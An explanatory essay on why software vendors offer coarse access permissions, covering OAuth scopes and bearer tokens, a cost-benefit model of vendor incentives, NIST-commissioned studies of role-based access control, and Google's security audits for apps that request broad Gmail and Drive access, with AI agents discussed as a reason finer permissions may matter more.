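# Why software vendors offer coarse permissions, and whether AI agents will change that

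## Permissions, tokens and a vendor's reasons to keep them coarse

A permission is a rule that allows a particular person or program to perform a particular action on specific data or equipment. Business software vendors decide which permissions their customers can set. Fine-grained permissions let a customer limit access by action, object and time, while coarse permissions cover a whole account or product. Most business software offers only coarse permissions for outside programs, so a customer must give such a program broad access or none.

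Computer scientists were recommending narrower access by the 1970s. Vendors still seldom offer it, largely because of who pays and who benefits, and AI agents have made the problem more important. An agent is an AI system that chooses its own steps and carries out tasks by calling other software. It works fast and sometimes makes mistakes, which can affect anything it has access to. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that fine-grained permission control "remains uncommon in practice", even among agent systems. One such system, IronClaw, has only four permissions for its tools. The paper predicts that finer control will spread as security requirements tighten, but vendors will need a reason to offer it.

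### How a program gets access

Suppose a retailer rents servers from a cloud vendor. The retailer's software writes logs, which are dated records of sign-ins, payments and pages that failed to load. The retailer buys a monitoring program from another firm to read those logs and raise an alarm when something breaks. The program doesn't need to delete logs, let alone change the servers.

It reaches the logs through the vendor's API, the interface through which one program sends commands to another. One command fetches the last hour of logs. The same API may also accept commands to delete a log or a whole server, and permissions decide which commands a given program may send. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), still the usual starting point, gives permission to read, as distinct from permission to write, as its example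 of a permission.

Vendors often bundle permissions into roles, which are named sets of permissions for people or programs that do the same job. In an airline example from Saltzer and Schroeder, a reservation agent might make and cancel bookings, while a boarding agent might also print the passenger list for a flight. According to Google Cloud's *Access control with IAM*, roles determine who can read log data through the API of Google's cloud logging service, and whoever receives a role receives every permission in it.

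The monitoring program must also prove that the retailer has given it access. Programs once did this with the customer's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with that approach: the program gained "overly broad access", the customer could not limit it to some of the data or to a set period, and the customer could shut out one program only by changing the password, which shut out all of them. OAuth, the standard this document defines, lets a user authorise one service to act on their account at another without sharing a password. The program instead receives an access token, a string of characters that it presents to the API as proof of access.

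In the retailer's case, the monitoring program first requests access to the logs. An administrator at the retailer signs in with the vendor, so the program never receives the password, and approves the request. The program sends that approval to the vendor's authorization server, which checks the program's identity and issues a token. The program then includes the token with each command, and the server that holds the logs validates it before responding.

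Each token has a scope, a label for the kinds of action the token allows. Hardt's standard lets each vendor define its own scopes, so a vendor can have one scope for reading logs and another for deleting them, or a single scope for everything.

The later *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) is more demanding, recommending that a token carry only the privileges its use requires, limited to certain actions on certain resources. The server should then check every request against the token and refuse any mismatch. This is a "should" in the sense used in internet standards, so a vendor may depart from it for good reason. A program that exceeds its scope receives a 403 "Forbidden" error. Under the rule quoted in Vladimir Dzhuvinov's *RAR's equivalent of insufficient_scope* (2025), the server is allowed, but not required, to name the scope the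 command needed.

The usual kind of token is a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use (Jones and Hardt, 2012, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage*). A thief who copies the monitoring program's token gets whatever access the retailer gave the program, which includes the ability to delete the servers if the vendor's only scope is "everything".

### Limiting by action, object and time

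The retailer might want to narrow the token in several ways at once. It could let the program read logs but not delete them (a limit by action), and give it access to the payment system's logs but not to staff sign-in records (a limit by object). It could also make the token expire after an hour, so that a copy left in an old file would no longer work.

Scopes handle actions well, and OAuth lets tokens expire, as Hardt's sample token does after 3,600 seconds. Restricting access to particular objects takes more work. For logs, Google offers log views, each of which gives a user access to only some of the stored logs. A customer can create at most 30 views for each store of logs, according to Google Cloud's *Configure log views on a log bucket*. Lightstep could not limit access to logs independently in its Cloud Observability product until it added a separate permission for them, according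 to its *Expanded RBAC features* (RBAC stands for role-based access control).

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that no amount of splitting scopes will limit a program to the objects its task involves, because a scope covers a kind of action rather than particular objects. The argument is most convincing when nobody can list the objects in advance. If a program must read the logs of whichever server has just failed, the administrator cannot name that server in the token when approving access. The argument is weaker when the customer can name the objects in advance, since Lodderstedt and colleagues point to an existing field in OAuth requests that can list both resources and actions.

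### Least privilege and its limits

The case for narrow access rests on the principle of least privilege, which says that a person or program should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", in Saltzer and Schroeder's words. They mainly wanted to limit the damage from "an accident or error", a concern that applies to an AI agent's mistakes at least as much as to theft. They also noted that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to audit if few programs held it. Over-granting is the opposite practice of giving a person or program more permissions than its task needs.

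Saltzer and Schroeder list least privilege as one of eight design principles, which they describe as warnings, not absolute rules. The first principle, economy of mechanism, can conflict with it. They argue that a protection system should be small and simple because people won't notice a flaw that opens an unwanted access path during normal use. A vendor whose software checks forty permissions has more places where such a flaw could occur than one whose software checks two.

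Security specialists' desire for finer permissions does not prove that vendors underprovide them. Economists call something underprovided when the benefits of supplying more of it, to everyone affected, would exceed the full cost. For finer permissions, that cost includes the vendor's engineering, the time customers spend choosing settings, and the work that stops when a legitimate program is denied access. If few customers would use finer permissions, coarse ones may be efficient.

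*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) gives arithmetic that supports this view, though the paper is about the security advice that experts give to ordinary computer users. Suppose an attack strikes 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. The average loss is six minutes per user per year. A precaution that every user must take then wastes more time than the attack if it takes each of them more than about one second a day, even if it works perfectly.

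Permissions have the same structure, but two differences favour them somewhat. A company sets up a token once and may leave it alone for years, whereas the users Herley describes have to make an effort every day. Herley also drew heavily on bank fraud, where banks refund most losses, but they don't compensate a company for a deleted database. The limited evidence on use is mixed. Smetters and Good (2009) analysed more than ten years of data from corporate document-sharing systems and found that users rarely needed to change access policies. But the policies they did set were quite complex, so an all-or-nothing choice would have served those users badly.

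### Why a vendor might hold back

Fine-grained permissions have always taken a lot of work to build. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished "all-or-nothing" systems, which either isolate users from one another or share with all alike, from systems that control who may use each item. They wrote that the second kind was straightforward in concept but "surprisingly intricate" to build, and in 1975 only a few complete examples existed. The system must check every access to every object, including during recovery and maintenance. Changing permissions is harder still. If the retailer withdraws the monitoring program's access mid-task, the vendor must already have decided whether to cut the program off at once or let it finish.

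Finer permissions also lead to support calls. Administrators often respond to an access-denied error by granting more access than necessary. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) traces many of the resulting security holes to trial and error, which it attributes to error messages that contain too little information. *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) reaches much the same conclusion. A vendor that adds forty permissions without improving its error messages could pay for more support and gain little extra security.

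Customers may not ask for finer permissions. Bartsch and Sasse (2012), in *How Users Bypass Access Control*, studied 118 people's experiences with access controls at one multinational company and note that the people who make security decisions often don't see the problems these controls cause. Those decision-makers are therefore unlikely to press a vendor to fix those problems.

Even buyers who care about security have trouble judging it. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson explained the consequences using the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. In the example, 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000, but at that price only owners of bad cars will sell. Once buyers notice, the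 price falls to $1,000 and the good cars disappear from the market. Anderson and Moore argue in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that software buyers likewise will not pay extra for security they cannot measure, and that vendors often do not know how secure their products are either.

The lemons argument only partly fits permissions. A buyer can learn from the documentation whether a vendor offers a read-only token, but will find it much harder to learn whether the server enforces the limit on every command or how likely misuse is. A buyer who knows neither has little idea what the feature is worth.

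Anderson put even more weight on who bears the loss. When an American customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer mistaken or lying, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had less fraud and spent less on security. Four countries are a small sample, and their banks surely differed in other ways, but the retailer's vendor has a similar incentive to be careless. If someone misuses the monitoring program's token, the retailer loses its data, while the vendor loses only what its contracts require it to pay and any business it loses through damage to its reputation. By 2006 vendors had succeeded in "dumping most software risks", in the words of Anderson and Moore.

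Customers have a weaker version of the same problem. Anderson, following the economist Hal Varian, notes that people might happily spend $100 to protect their own computers but hardly $1 to stop attackers from using those computers against Amazon. Similarly, a retailer whose leaked logs would mostly hurt its shoppers has less reason to demand narrow tokens than the shoppers would.

Some vendors also need to please outside developers. A cloud service attracts more customers as more programs connect to it, so its vendor may try harder to please the makers of those programs than to please customers. Anderson's example is Windows NT, a Microsoft operating system of the 1990s. It had access controls, but they were often irrelevant because most applications ran with an administrator's privileges or required something equally dangerous. Anderson argues that compulsory security "would subtract value"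 because it would make developers' work harder. If the vendor offered many scopes, the firm behind the monitoring program would likewise have to choose among them and write code for each possible refusal, so it might prefer to build for a rival with one scope.

Competition may soften this. Arce (2019), in *Cybersecurity and Platform Competition*, points out that several operating systems and cloud services coexist, although Anderson expected such markets to end with one dominant firm. Arce models a market in which security helps a platform keep its users from switching, so platforms compete on it. However, the model assumes that users consider each platform's chance of resisting an attack, which buyers in a market for lemons cannot do.

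A vendor may also build finer permissions and charge heavily for them. Anderson quotes the French economist Jules Dupuit, who observed in 1849 that railways left third-class carriages without roofs, though roofs were cheap, to frighten passengers who could afford second class out of travelling third. Software companies similarly disable some features of a full program and sell the result as a cheap edition. A cloud vendor could offer only coarse tokens in its basic plan and reserve fine ones for its most expensive plan. This would give it more reason to develop fine tokens, but customers on the basic plan would go without them, even if they cost little to include.

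### The vendor's test

All of these considerations fit into one inequality. Let *N* be the customers' net benefit from finer permissions, that is, the losses they avoid minus what they spend on set-up. The vendor captures a share *s* of that benefit through higher prices or extra sales. It also avoids some losses of its own, *L*. Against this stand the cost of development, *D*, the cost of support, *H*, and the profit it forgoes, *A*, when developers or customers find the product harder to use and adopt something else. The vendor builds if

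*sN* + *L* > *D* + *H* + *A*

Buyers who cannot judge security keep *s* low, but the vendor can raise it by charging more for control. *N* is low when customers would not use the feature. *L* is small when losses fall on others, and *A* is higher when the vendor depends on outside developers.

For society as a whole, *s* drops out because a price only moves money from one party to another. Society gains from finer permissions if *N* + *L*, plus whatever third parties such as the retailer's shoppers save, exceeds *D* + *H* plus the value of any adoption that is lost entirely rather than moving to a rival. Underprovision occurs when finer permissions pass this test but fail the vendor's.

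An invented example shows how wide the gap can be. A vendor has 10,000 customers, and each year one in 1,000 loses $200,000 to a misused access token, so ten customers lose $2m in total. Finer tokens would halve these losses, saving customers $1m a year, or $5m over five years, ignoring interest. Customers would spend $100 each on set-up, or $1m in total, so *N* is $4m. The vendor would spend $3m on building and support. For simplicity, *L*, *A* and the savings of third parties are all zero.

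Society would gain $1m if the vendor built. But a vendor that captures a quarter of the customers' net benefit would spend $3m to earn $1m, so it does not build.

If misuse is *k* times as frequent, customers avoid losses of $5m × *k*, and the vendor builds finer tokens when a quarter of $(5*k* − 1)m exceeds its own cost of $3m. That happens when *k* is greater than 2.6, meaning that misuse affects more than about one customer in 385 each year. At the original rate of misuse, the vendor builds them once its own cost falls below $1m. The table gives the five-year sums at these thresholds and at the point where finer tokens stop being worth their cost to society.

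| Invented case | Losses customers avoid | Customers' net benefit | Vendor's quarter | Vendor's cost | Vendor's gain | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $5m | $4m | $1m | $3m | −$2m | $1m |
| Misuse 2.6 times as frequent | $13m | $12m | $3m | $3m | 0 | $9m |
| Vendor's cost falls to $1m | $5m | $4m | $1m | $1m | 0 | $3m |
| Misuse 0.8 times as frequent | $4m | $3m | $0.75m | $3m | −$2.25m | 0 |

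Below 0.8 times the original rate, the vendor is right not to build finer tokens. Between 0.8 and 2.6 times, finer tokens would be worth building, but the vendor does not build them. The original figures also assume that every customer uses the finer tokens. If fewer than three-quarters did, the benefit would no longer cover the vendor's $3m cost, and the rival view that coarse tokens are efficient would be correct for this market.

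Making the vendor bear some of the losses would also lead it to build finer permissions. Suppose a law or contract made the vendor pay a share of each customer's loss, and the vendor still captured a quarter of the net benefit that remained with customers. It would then build them once its share of the loss was a little over half.

AI agents could push a vendor across either threshold in the table. They could make misuse more frequent. *Beyond OAuth* describes reusing OAuth-style bearer tokens as the natural pattern when agents call outside services, and an agent with a broad token can do a great deal before anyone notices. PocketOS lost its database at the hosting company Railway through a misused token, though one case doesn't show how often this happens. Agents that write code could also make finer permissions cheaper to build. The cost would have to fall from $3m to less than $1m, however,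 and some of that money goes on support, where writing code faster helps less.

Agents might also take over the customers' set-up, but this would matter little to the vendor. If set-up were free, the customers' net benefit would rise to $5m and the vendor's quarter share to $1.25m, still far below its cost. The vendor would build finer permissions if two moderate changes happened together, with misuse becoming 1.8 times as frequent and the vendor's cost falling to just under $2m. Neither change would be enough alone.

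## Role-based access control: what it cost and who paid

Before roles became common, most companies used access control lists. Each file, database or application had its own list of the people who could use it. When a bank clerk moved from payments to loans, an administrator had to go through the lists, deleting the clerk from some and adding them to others. People ask for access they lack but rarely ask anyone to take access away, so old permissions piled up. With roles, the administrator removes the clerk from one role and adds them to another.

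Programmers had used roles informally since the 1970s. In 1992 David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the first formal model of how roles should work. Vendors including IBM, Sybase and Siemens began developing products based on it in 1994, according to NIST's *Role Based Access Control RBAC*. NIST later merged its model with one by Ravi Sandhu, then at George Mason University, and the result became an American national standard in 2004.

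NIST twice commissioned RTI International, a non-profit research institute, to estimate the costs and savings of role-based access control. *The Economic Impact of Role-Based Access Control* (Gallaher, O'Connor and Kropp, 2002) forecast them, and *2010 Economic Analysis of Role-Based Access Control* (O'Connor and Loomis, 2010) estimated them retrospectively.

### How RTI estimated the savings

Between July and September 2010, O'Connor and Loomis surveyed managers responsible for access control. More than 150 firms gave usable answers. The participating companies employed 2 million people, about 4.5% of the staff of US organizations with more than 500 employees. O'Connor and Loomis recruited the managers through a research group, a professional association and IT blogs, so the respondents probably cared more about access control than most managers do. They nevertheless applied the sample's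 average rate of adoption to all large organizations in the industries they covered.

Each kind of saving is the number of hours saved per employee multiplied by the hourly cost of the staff involved, estimated at twice the average wage to cover benefits and overheads. New staff, for example, waited 6.56 fewer hours for their permissions when the employer used roles. They got 58% of their normal work done while waiting, so each shorter wait saved 2.76 hours of work. Employers set up 0.20 new users per employee each year, so the saving averages 0.55 hours per employee, worth about $30 a year at the finance industry's hourly cost of $54.62.

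| Per employee, in 2009 dollars | Saving each year | Cost of adoption, paid once |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators' time granting and removing permissions | $2.38 | |
| Staff time lost waiting for permissions (finance industry) | $29.80 | |
| Reviewing and maintaining the rules on who has access | $110.74 | |
| Business managers' time | | $132.28 |
| IT staff's time | | $69.37 |
| Software, hardware and outside services | | $39.36 |
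| Total | $142.92 | $241.01 |

Their formula also has a term for security, but they put no number on it because the benefit varied too much between organizations. In the earlier study, companies had considered details of their security violations too sensitive to share. The security benefit could be large. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9bn ($7.2bn) to a trader's fictitious trades, which were possible because nobody had removed old back-office permissions from his account. That loss exceeds what O'Connor and Loomis estimate US organizations spent on adopting roles in 16 years, though a company that uses roles can also forget to remove an old role from someone's account.

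The measured savings from roles are therefore in office labour. They come from having thousands of employees who join, leave and change jobs, and whose access someone must review. A customer that connects three outside programs to its accounts has little of that work to save. Its main gain from narrower permissions would be security, which RTI did not quantify.

### A small cost for vendors and a large one for customers

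O'Connor and Loomis estimate that roles saved American organizations $11bn between 1994 and 2009, before subtracting $5bn in adoption costs. The share of employees in large organizations with at least some permissions managed through roles rose from 2.5% in 1995 to 40.5% in 2009. This measure is generous because it counts employees even if roles govern only a few of their permissions. In health care, a trade association reported in 2009 that 76% of organizations used roles, but only 34% of RTI's respondents used them as the main way to control access to health records.

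Software developers spent far less than their customers. Adding roles to their products cost developers about $6.2m a year, or $69m in all, which is 1.4% of what customers spent on adoption. According to Gallaher and colleagues, the average developer spent $550,000, or roughly $680,000 in 2009 dollars. A customer with 10,000 employees would have spent $2.4m.

The estimate of developers' spending is less reliable than the estimate of customers' spending. It comes from the 2002 study, done when few products with roles were on sale. O'Connor and Loomis confirmed it with developers but did not make a new estimate, and their table includes it only for 1996 to 2006. Extending it to 2009 would raise the total to about $87m, still under 2% of customers' spending. The true figure would have to be seven times as high to reach 10%.

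Customers' costs also include the software they bought, so some money is counted twice, first as a vendor's development cost and then in the price the customer paid. O'Connor and Loomis acknowledge that this inflates the customers' side. But customers spent only about $800m, or a sixth of their adoption costs, on software, hardware and outside services. The rest, more than $4bn, went on their own staff's time. The $800m is over ten times what developers spent, so vendors as a group probably recovered their costs, even though part of it went to consultants and hardware makers.

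Gallaher and colleagues underestimated how much work customers would face. They projected a net benefit of $671m by 2006, using an adoption cost of $78.36 per employee from a case study of one insurance company. The later survey found that adoption cost about two and a half times as much after adjusting for inflation, and took 18 months instead of 12. Their forecast of how many employees would have role-managed permissions was roughly right.

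These figures are weak evidence of what it costs a vendor to make permissions finer. A role bundles permissions that the software already has, so adding roles cannot divide access more finely than those permissions do. Many applications had only one permission, to run the program. Managers told RTI that many older systems did not divide access finely enough for roles to work at all.

### Why vendors hesitated

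According to Gallaher and colleagues, several things discouraged developers from adding roles in the 1990s, even if roles were cheap to develop. One was that the industry had no shared definition of a role. Some products used the word to mean any group of users, while others had a few fixed roles such as "manager" or "teller". Buyers could not easily compare them, so a vendor with a better design had trouble getting credit for it, much as the seller of a good car does in Akerlof's used-car market. Without an agreed model, developers also could not predict how long the work would take or whether it would succeed.

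Rivals could also have copied the results. A vendor that worked out a sound general model would have paid for all the research itself, and competitors could then have reverse-engineered its product or designed around its patents. Such a model has the features of a public good, because one firm's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep other firms from using it. Private firms tend to supply too little of such goods. This argument applies to the shared model and its vocabulary, but much less to the code in a vendor's own product, which the vendor can sell.

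NIST therefore paid for the shared work, spending $2.6m to publish the model, build prototypes, run workshops and draft the standard. Most of the companies RTI interviewed for the 2002 study said they would not have pursued this basic work on their own. Industry experts thought developers would have arrived at the same features without NIST, but a year later and at slightly higher cost.

O'Connor and Loomis use that one-year estimate to credit NIST with $1.1bn of benefits, which NIST has publicised as $249 for every public dollar. A one-year delay in adoption would have pushed the last year of savings, 2009, out of the period studied, and net savings that year were $1.1bn. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the experts' guess about the delay, and NIST commissioned the study. But at the 2009 rate, a one-month delay would have cost about $90m, so the public money was well spent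 even if the guess was far too high.

The standard did not lead vendors to build the full model, which includes constraints such as a rule that nobody may hold both the role that requests payments and the role that approves them. Developers told RTI in the 2002 interviews that constraints cost more to include than they added to the product. Customers could get a similar effect by designing their roles carefully, which moved the work from the vendor to the customer. The standard also did not settle what an "accountant" role should contain in each product. In 2010, 55% of adopters still had trouble because roles differed between applications.

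### How audit laws created demand

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires public companies in the United States to report on the internal controls that keep their financial data accurate. To do this, a company has to know who could change its accounts, and whether anyone could both request and approve a payment. With access control lists, finding out what one person can do means checking every list, and the entries may be technical names that mean nothing to the business manager who has to approve them. The Act does not require companies to use roles, but roles give that manager something they can judge, such as whether someone should be an "accounts clerk".

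Other rules had similar effects. US laws on health records (1996) and banking (1999) required companies to limit who could see personal data. The payment card industry's security standard, which is not a law, went further by requiring companies to use roles to control access to cardholder data.

O'Connor and Loomis attribute 80% of the savings from roles to easier review and maintenance of access rules. Gallaher and colleagues did not quantify this benefit in 2002, when the main audit laws were new or not yet in force. Adoption grew from 10.7% of employees in 2002 to 23% in 2006, and managers named compliance with Sarbanes-Oxley among their reasons for using roles.

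The timing alone does not prove that the law caused the growth. The national standard arrived in 2004, and widely used products were gaining built-in roles in the same years. Formal certification, the work most directly tied to the law, accounted for only $118m of the $11bn saved. Most of the rest came from routine upkeep, some of which companies would have to do even without an auditor. O'Connor and Loomis also appear to apply the time savings that managers reported in 2010 to every year back to 1995, well before Sarbanes-Oxley, so the estimate of about $1.8bn in upkeep savings before 2003 may be too high.

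Audit laws probably raised demand for role-based access control by making it expensive for a company not to know who had access to what. The laws placed this duty on customers and did not change vendors' liability, but they gave vendors buyers who had a deadline and a budget.

### Role engineering

Customers spent most of their role-based access control money on role engineering, the work of deciding which roles an organization needs and which permissions belong in each. It starts with listing the existing permissions and giving them names that managers understand. The organization can then work from the top down. Staff who know a job describe its steps, and IT staff find the permissions each step requires. This takes a lot of labour but produces roles that people recognise.

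Software can also build roles from the bottom up by finding groups of permissions that many employees already share. This is faster, but it copies past mistakes. If half the clerks hold a permission they should have lost years ago, the software may build it into the clerk role. It may also produce roles that nobody can interpret. A clerk and a loan officer might need identical permissions, but if both hold a role called "loan officer", a reviewer will think the clerk was given the wrong role.

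Business managers' time was the largest expense in adoption, at 55% of the cost per employee. A vendor can supply tools that suggest roles, but it cannot decide for a customer who should approve loans. The work also continues after launch, because roles accumulate unnecessary permissions, as individual users do. One organization in the survey had created so many roles that assigning and maintaining them became a burden.

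In the early 2000s, some companies tried to switch all their systems to role-based access in a single project. O'Connor and Loomis report that these projects were too large to succeed, and that the failures reduced enthusiasm for roles. A large company might have hundreds of applications, some too old to support roles, and some employees whose duties fit no standard job. Every exception required either another role or a permission granted outside the role system. Consultants began recommending that companies start with their most important systems, and most organizations that adopted roles did so gradually.

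By 2010 most business software on sale included roles or worked with them, but in 2009 three-fifths of employees in large organizations had no permissions managed through roles. So the main obstacle to adopting roles had shifted from whether vendors supported them to whether customers could put them to use.

Small firms had less to gain. Designing a role takes about as much thought for three people as for three thousand, and the role saves time only when people enter or leave the job. A supermarket chain with thousands of cashiers and high turnover saves time on each hire and departure with a single cashier role. An office of ten people with ten different jobs would need ten roles, and could as easily keep a list of each person's permissions. O'Connor and Loomis left out organizations with fewer than 500 employees because they had too little data on them, so the size of the difference is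 unknown. Small firms could still use the roles that vendors built into their products, as 78% of the adopters in the survey did. Some of those adopters spent little or nothing on extra software, though they still had to assign staff to the work.

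## Google's OAuth scopes: from open access to audited access

Customers bore most of the burden of adopting roles, but when Google tightened control over access to its users' mail and files, much of the burden fell on outside developers. Since 2019, developers whose apps request broad access to consumer accounts have had to pass a review, and many must also pay for a yearly security assessment. Google has done less to divide that access into narrower permissions.

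### From consent screen to API call

Take an app that finds newsletters in a Gmail inbox and unsubscribes the user from them. Its developer first registers it with Google and supplies the web address to which Google should return users. The standard by Hardt then lays out this sequence:

1. The user clicks a "connect" button, and the app sends the user's browser to Google's authorization server. The request names the app and the scopes it wants.
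2. Google signs the user in and shows a consent screen listing the access the app has requested.
3. If the user agrees, Google sends the browser back to the app's registered address with an authorization code. The app can use the code only once, and the standard recommends that it expire within ten minutes.
4. The app's server sends the code directly to Google, with proof of the app's own identity. Google replies with an access token, which the app presents with each request to the Gmail API, and often a second token, called a refresh token.

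Exchanging the code for a token keeps the access token out of the user's browser, where other people or programs might see it. The refresh token lets the app get a new access token when the old one expires, without asking the user again, so a one-hour access token doesn't limit the app to an hour of access. *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) reports that most providers end an app's access only after the app has gone six months without using it, and a few never end it.

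Hardt's standard specifies that an app lists its scopes as strings separated by spaces, but leaves their meaning to the vendor, in this case Google. The server may also grant less than the app requested, as long as it tells the app. So vendors have been free since 2012 to let users refuse part of a request. Hardt warned that the standard would probably produce many implementations that could not work together.

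### Scopes that cover a whole mailbox

Google's Gmail scopes mostly divide access by action. *Elevating user trust in our API ecosystem* (Wen, 2018) lists one scope for reading messages, others for composing them or changing settings, and one for the entire mailbox. None of these limits an app to messages from a particular sender. Li and colleagues point out that a travel service that needs only flight confirmations has to request access to every message.

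Li and colleagues installed 62 apps from Google's marketplace for work software and found that 50 of them (81%) requested more access than they seemed to need. The figure is rough because they picked the apps to cover many categories, not at random, and judged each app's needs from its description. They blame coarse scopes, though a developer can also request too much access when a narrower scope exists.

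Narrower scopes for mail would be hard to design. One app in the sample needs receipts and another needs hotel bookings, and Li and colleagues doubt that Google could build a scope for every such case or that developers could learn them all. Limiting when apps can access data looks easier, since 43 of the 62 apps needed it only during installation or when the user did something, such as saving a diagram. Gmail Add-ons, which Google launched in 2018, already work this way, sharing an email with the developer only when the user takes an action.

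Google has added some narrower scopes, including one for its calendar that shows only when a user is free or busy. For Gmail, it chose to check the developers who request access.

### Audits in place of narrower scopes

In *Project Strobe*, Smith (2018) announced the first results of a review, begun early that year, of outside developers' access to Google users' data. The review found a flaw in Google+, Google's social network, that could have let as many as 438 apps collect private profile details from up to 500,000 accounts. Google found no evidence of misuse. It closed the consumer version of the network and announced new limits on outside apps' access to Gmail data.

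From January 2019, only certain types of app, such as email programs and backup services, could request the broad Gmail scopes, which Google now calls "restricted". Developers could not sell the data or use it for market research. Developers of existing apps had to apply for review by mid-February or risk losing access at the end of March. If an app stored mail on its developer's servers, the developer also had to pass an outside security firm's assessment by the end of the year. The assessors would try to break into the app and check that it deleted data when users asked. Google put the fee at $15,000 to $75,000 or more, and the developer owed it even if the app failed.

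These rules covered consumer accounts. Companies paying for Google's business version could already block apps themselves. From July 2019, Google also stopped their new users from connecting unreviewed Gmail apps without an administrator's approval (Google, 2019).

An app that passes the assessment can still read the whole mailbox. The assessment makes data theft from the developer's servers less likely, but it doesn't reduce what a thief would get. The review somewhat discourages developers from requesting more access than they need, because Google requires them to use a narrower scope if a suitable one exists.

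Some developers wanted finer permissions instead of audits. James Ivings, whose small company made the unsubscribing app Leave Me Alone, told The Register that the audit fee could force the company to close (*Google's stunning plan to avoid apps slurping Gmail inboxes*, 2019). He suggested "more granular" access rules and complained that Google had approved only two firms to carry out the audits.

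Google's choice fits the vendor's test set out earlier. Dividing mailboxes more finely would have meant redesigning the API at Google's expense, whereas developers paid the assessors. Google would lose only if enough apps left to make Gmail less attractive. The founder of GMass, a Gmail extension, argued that Google should pay for the assessments because outside apps bring it customers. Having Google pay might also be more efficient, because a company has little reason to drop a check that finds nothing when others pay for it.

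He began the assessment process for GMass but decided to close a smaller product, Wordzen, because it wasn't worth the fee. He reported that two other Gmail services, Context.io and EmailMonkey, were also shutting down. Enforcement was uneven. Wordzen skipped the assessment and still had full mailbox access in early January 2020, according to GMass' *Live Updates on the Google OAuth verification process and security audit*.

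### Access to one file at a time

*Update on Project Strobe* (Smith, 2019) extended the policy to Google Drive. For Drive, Google could offer a finer permission, the drive.file scope, which lets an app open Google's file picker and access the files the user selects. Google recommended this scope in a message to one developer, posted online as *Private message regarding*, and noted that it requires neither approval nor a security assessment.

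The picker avoids much of the set-up work that makes fine-grained permissions unpopular. A user who wants to edit a document has to choose it anyway, and that choice also grants the permission, so nobody has to list the files in advance. The picker works badly for apps that must find files themselves, such as backup programs, or that keep whole folders synchronised.

Makers of such apps had to accept the assessments or give up broad access. Panic (2024), a small software company, described its experience with Transmit, a program for moving files between computers and online storage. Google blocked new Drive users from Transmit in 2019 and restored access in early 2020. In December 2023, Google cut off access again and required a new assessment. The assessment took nearly a month, including more than a week that engineers spent repairing scanning software that Google supplied, and found no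 security problems. Google then removed the option for developers to scan their own code. Panic decided to drop Drive support because it would have to pay an outside firm every year.

iA, which makes the writing app iA Writer, estimated that an assessment would cost one to two months of revenue, including staff time. During the review Google had suggested read-only access, which would have stopped users from saving their writing to Drive. iA took its Android app off sale, though it also blamed piracy and the difficulty of supporting thousands of kinds of phone, so the assessment was only part of the reason. The maker of another writing app, JotterPad, stopped synchronising users' Drive folders and switched to a more limited type of Drive storage.

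Other developers found the process manageable. Inbox Dog, a small Gmail service, paid about $550 and finished in two to three weeks. Along the way, its developers fixed weaknesses in the service, which had set no limit on how often someone could request new keys and had given users no way to delete theirs. Insync, whose main business is synchronising files, also passed and committed to doing so every year, its staff told hsiktas in *Future of Google Drive support in Insync?*. These accounts don't show how many developers gave up, since developers who leave have more reason to write about it than those who pay.

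Google's experience with Android suggests that many apps can work with less access to user data. After Google restricted access to text messages and call logs, the number of apps with that access fell by more than 98%. Smith wrote that the apps still provided their core services, some by using less sensitive permissions and others by dropping minor features. This is Google's own assessment, and people who used those features might not have considered them minor.

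### The current rules and prices

Google's *Restricted scope verification* still requires an assessment, at least every 12 months, of any app that can access restricted data from or through a server. Apps used only by their developer and a few acquaintances are exempt, as are apps a company builds for its own staff.

| Access requested | Google's review | Yearly security assessment |
|---|---|---|
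| Files the user picks in Drive | No approval needed for the scope | No |
| Permission to send mail but not read it | About 10 business days | No |
| Permission to read all mail or all Drive files | Up to several weeks | Yes, if data can pass through a server |

The rules effectively charge developers for broad access, which gives them a reason to choose a narrower scope if one exists. Otherwise, the rules only make the app more expensive to run.

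The price of an assessment has fallen sharply from Google's original minimum of $15,000. TAC Security's *Google CASA Partner* lists prices from $675 for the lower of two levels of assessment and from $5,400 for the higher. Google decides which level an app needs. At the lower level, a laboratory reviews evidence from the developer's own tests, and at the higher level it tests the app itself, according to Khalil's *Google CASA 2026* (2025). The number of requirements has also fallen, from 134 to 73, under the App Defense Alliance's *Update 03-29-2023* (2023). The alliance, which Google founded to improve app security, runs the assessment scheme. Google, Meta and Microsoft have sat on its steering committee since late 2023.

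Staff time can cost more than the fee. One developer quoted by iA spent 60 to 80 hours on an assessment, which would cost $4,500 to $6,000 at $75 an hour.

### Did Google tighten access because it could afford to?

Critics of large platforms often claim that these companies give developers generous access while they need them, then restrict it once the platform is established. In the vendor's test, a dominant platform loses less by annoying developers because they have nowhere else to go. The founder of GMass made this point about email, where Google and Microsoft were the only large providers and Microsoft might adopt the same rules. Ivings considered moving to Microsoft's Outlook, but he would have had to abandon many of his users.

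For comparison, researchers who examined 150 Facebook apps in 2008 found that 90% had access to private data they didn't need (described in Balash, Wu and colleagues, 2021, *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*). Facebook allowed broad access for years afterwards. It cut off most access to data about users' friends in 2015, when it was already dominant, which fits the critics' claim. Its next major restrictions came in 2018, after the press revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of people collected through a personality quiz.

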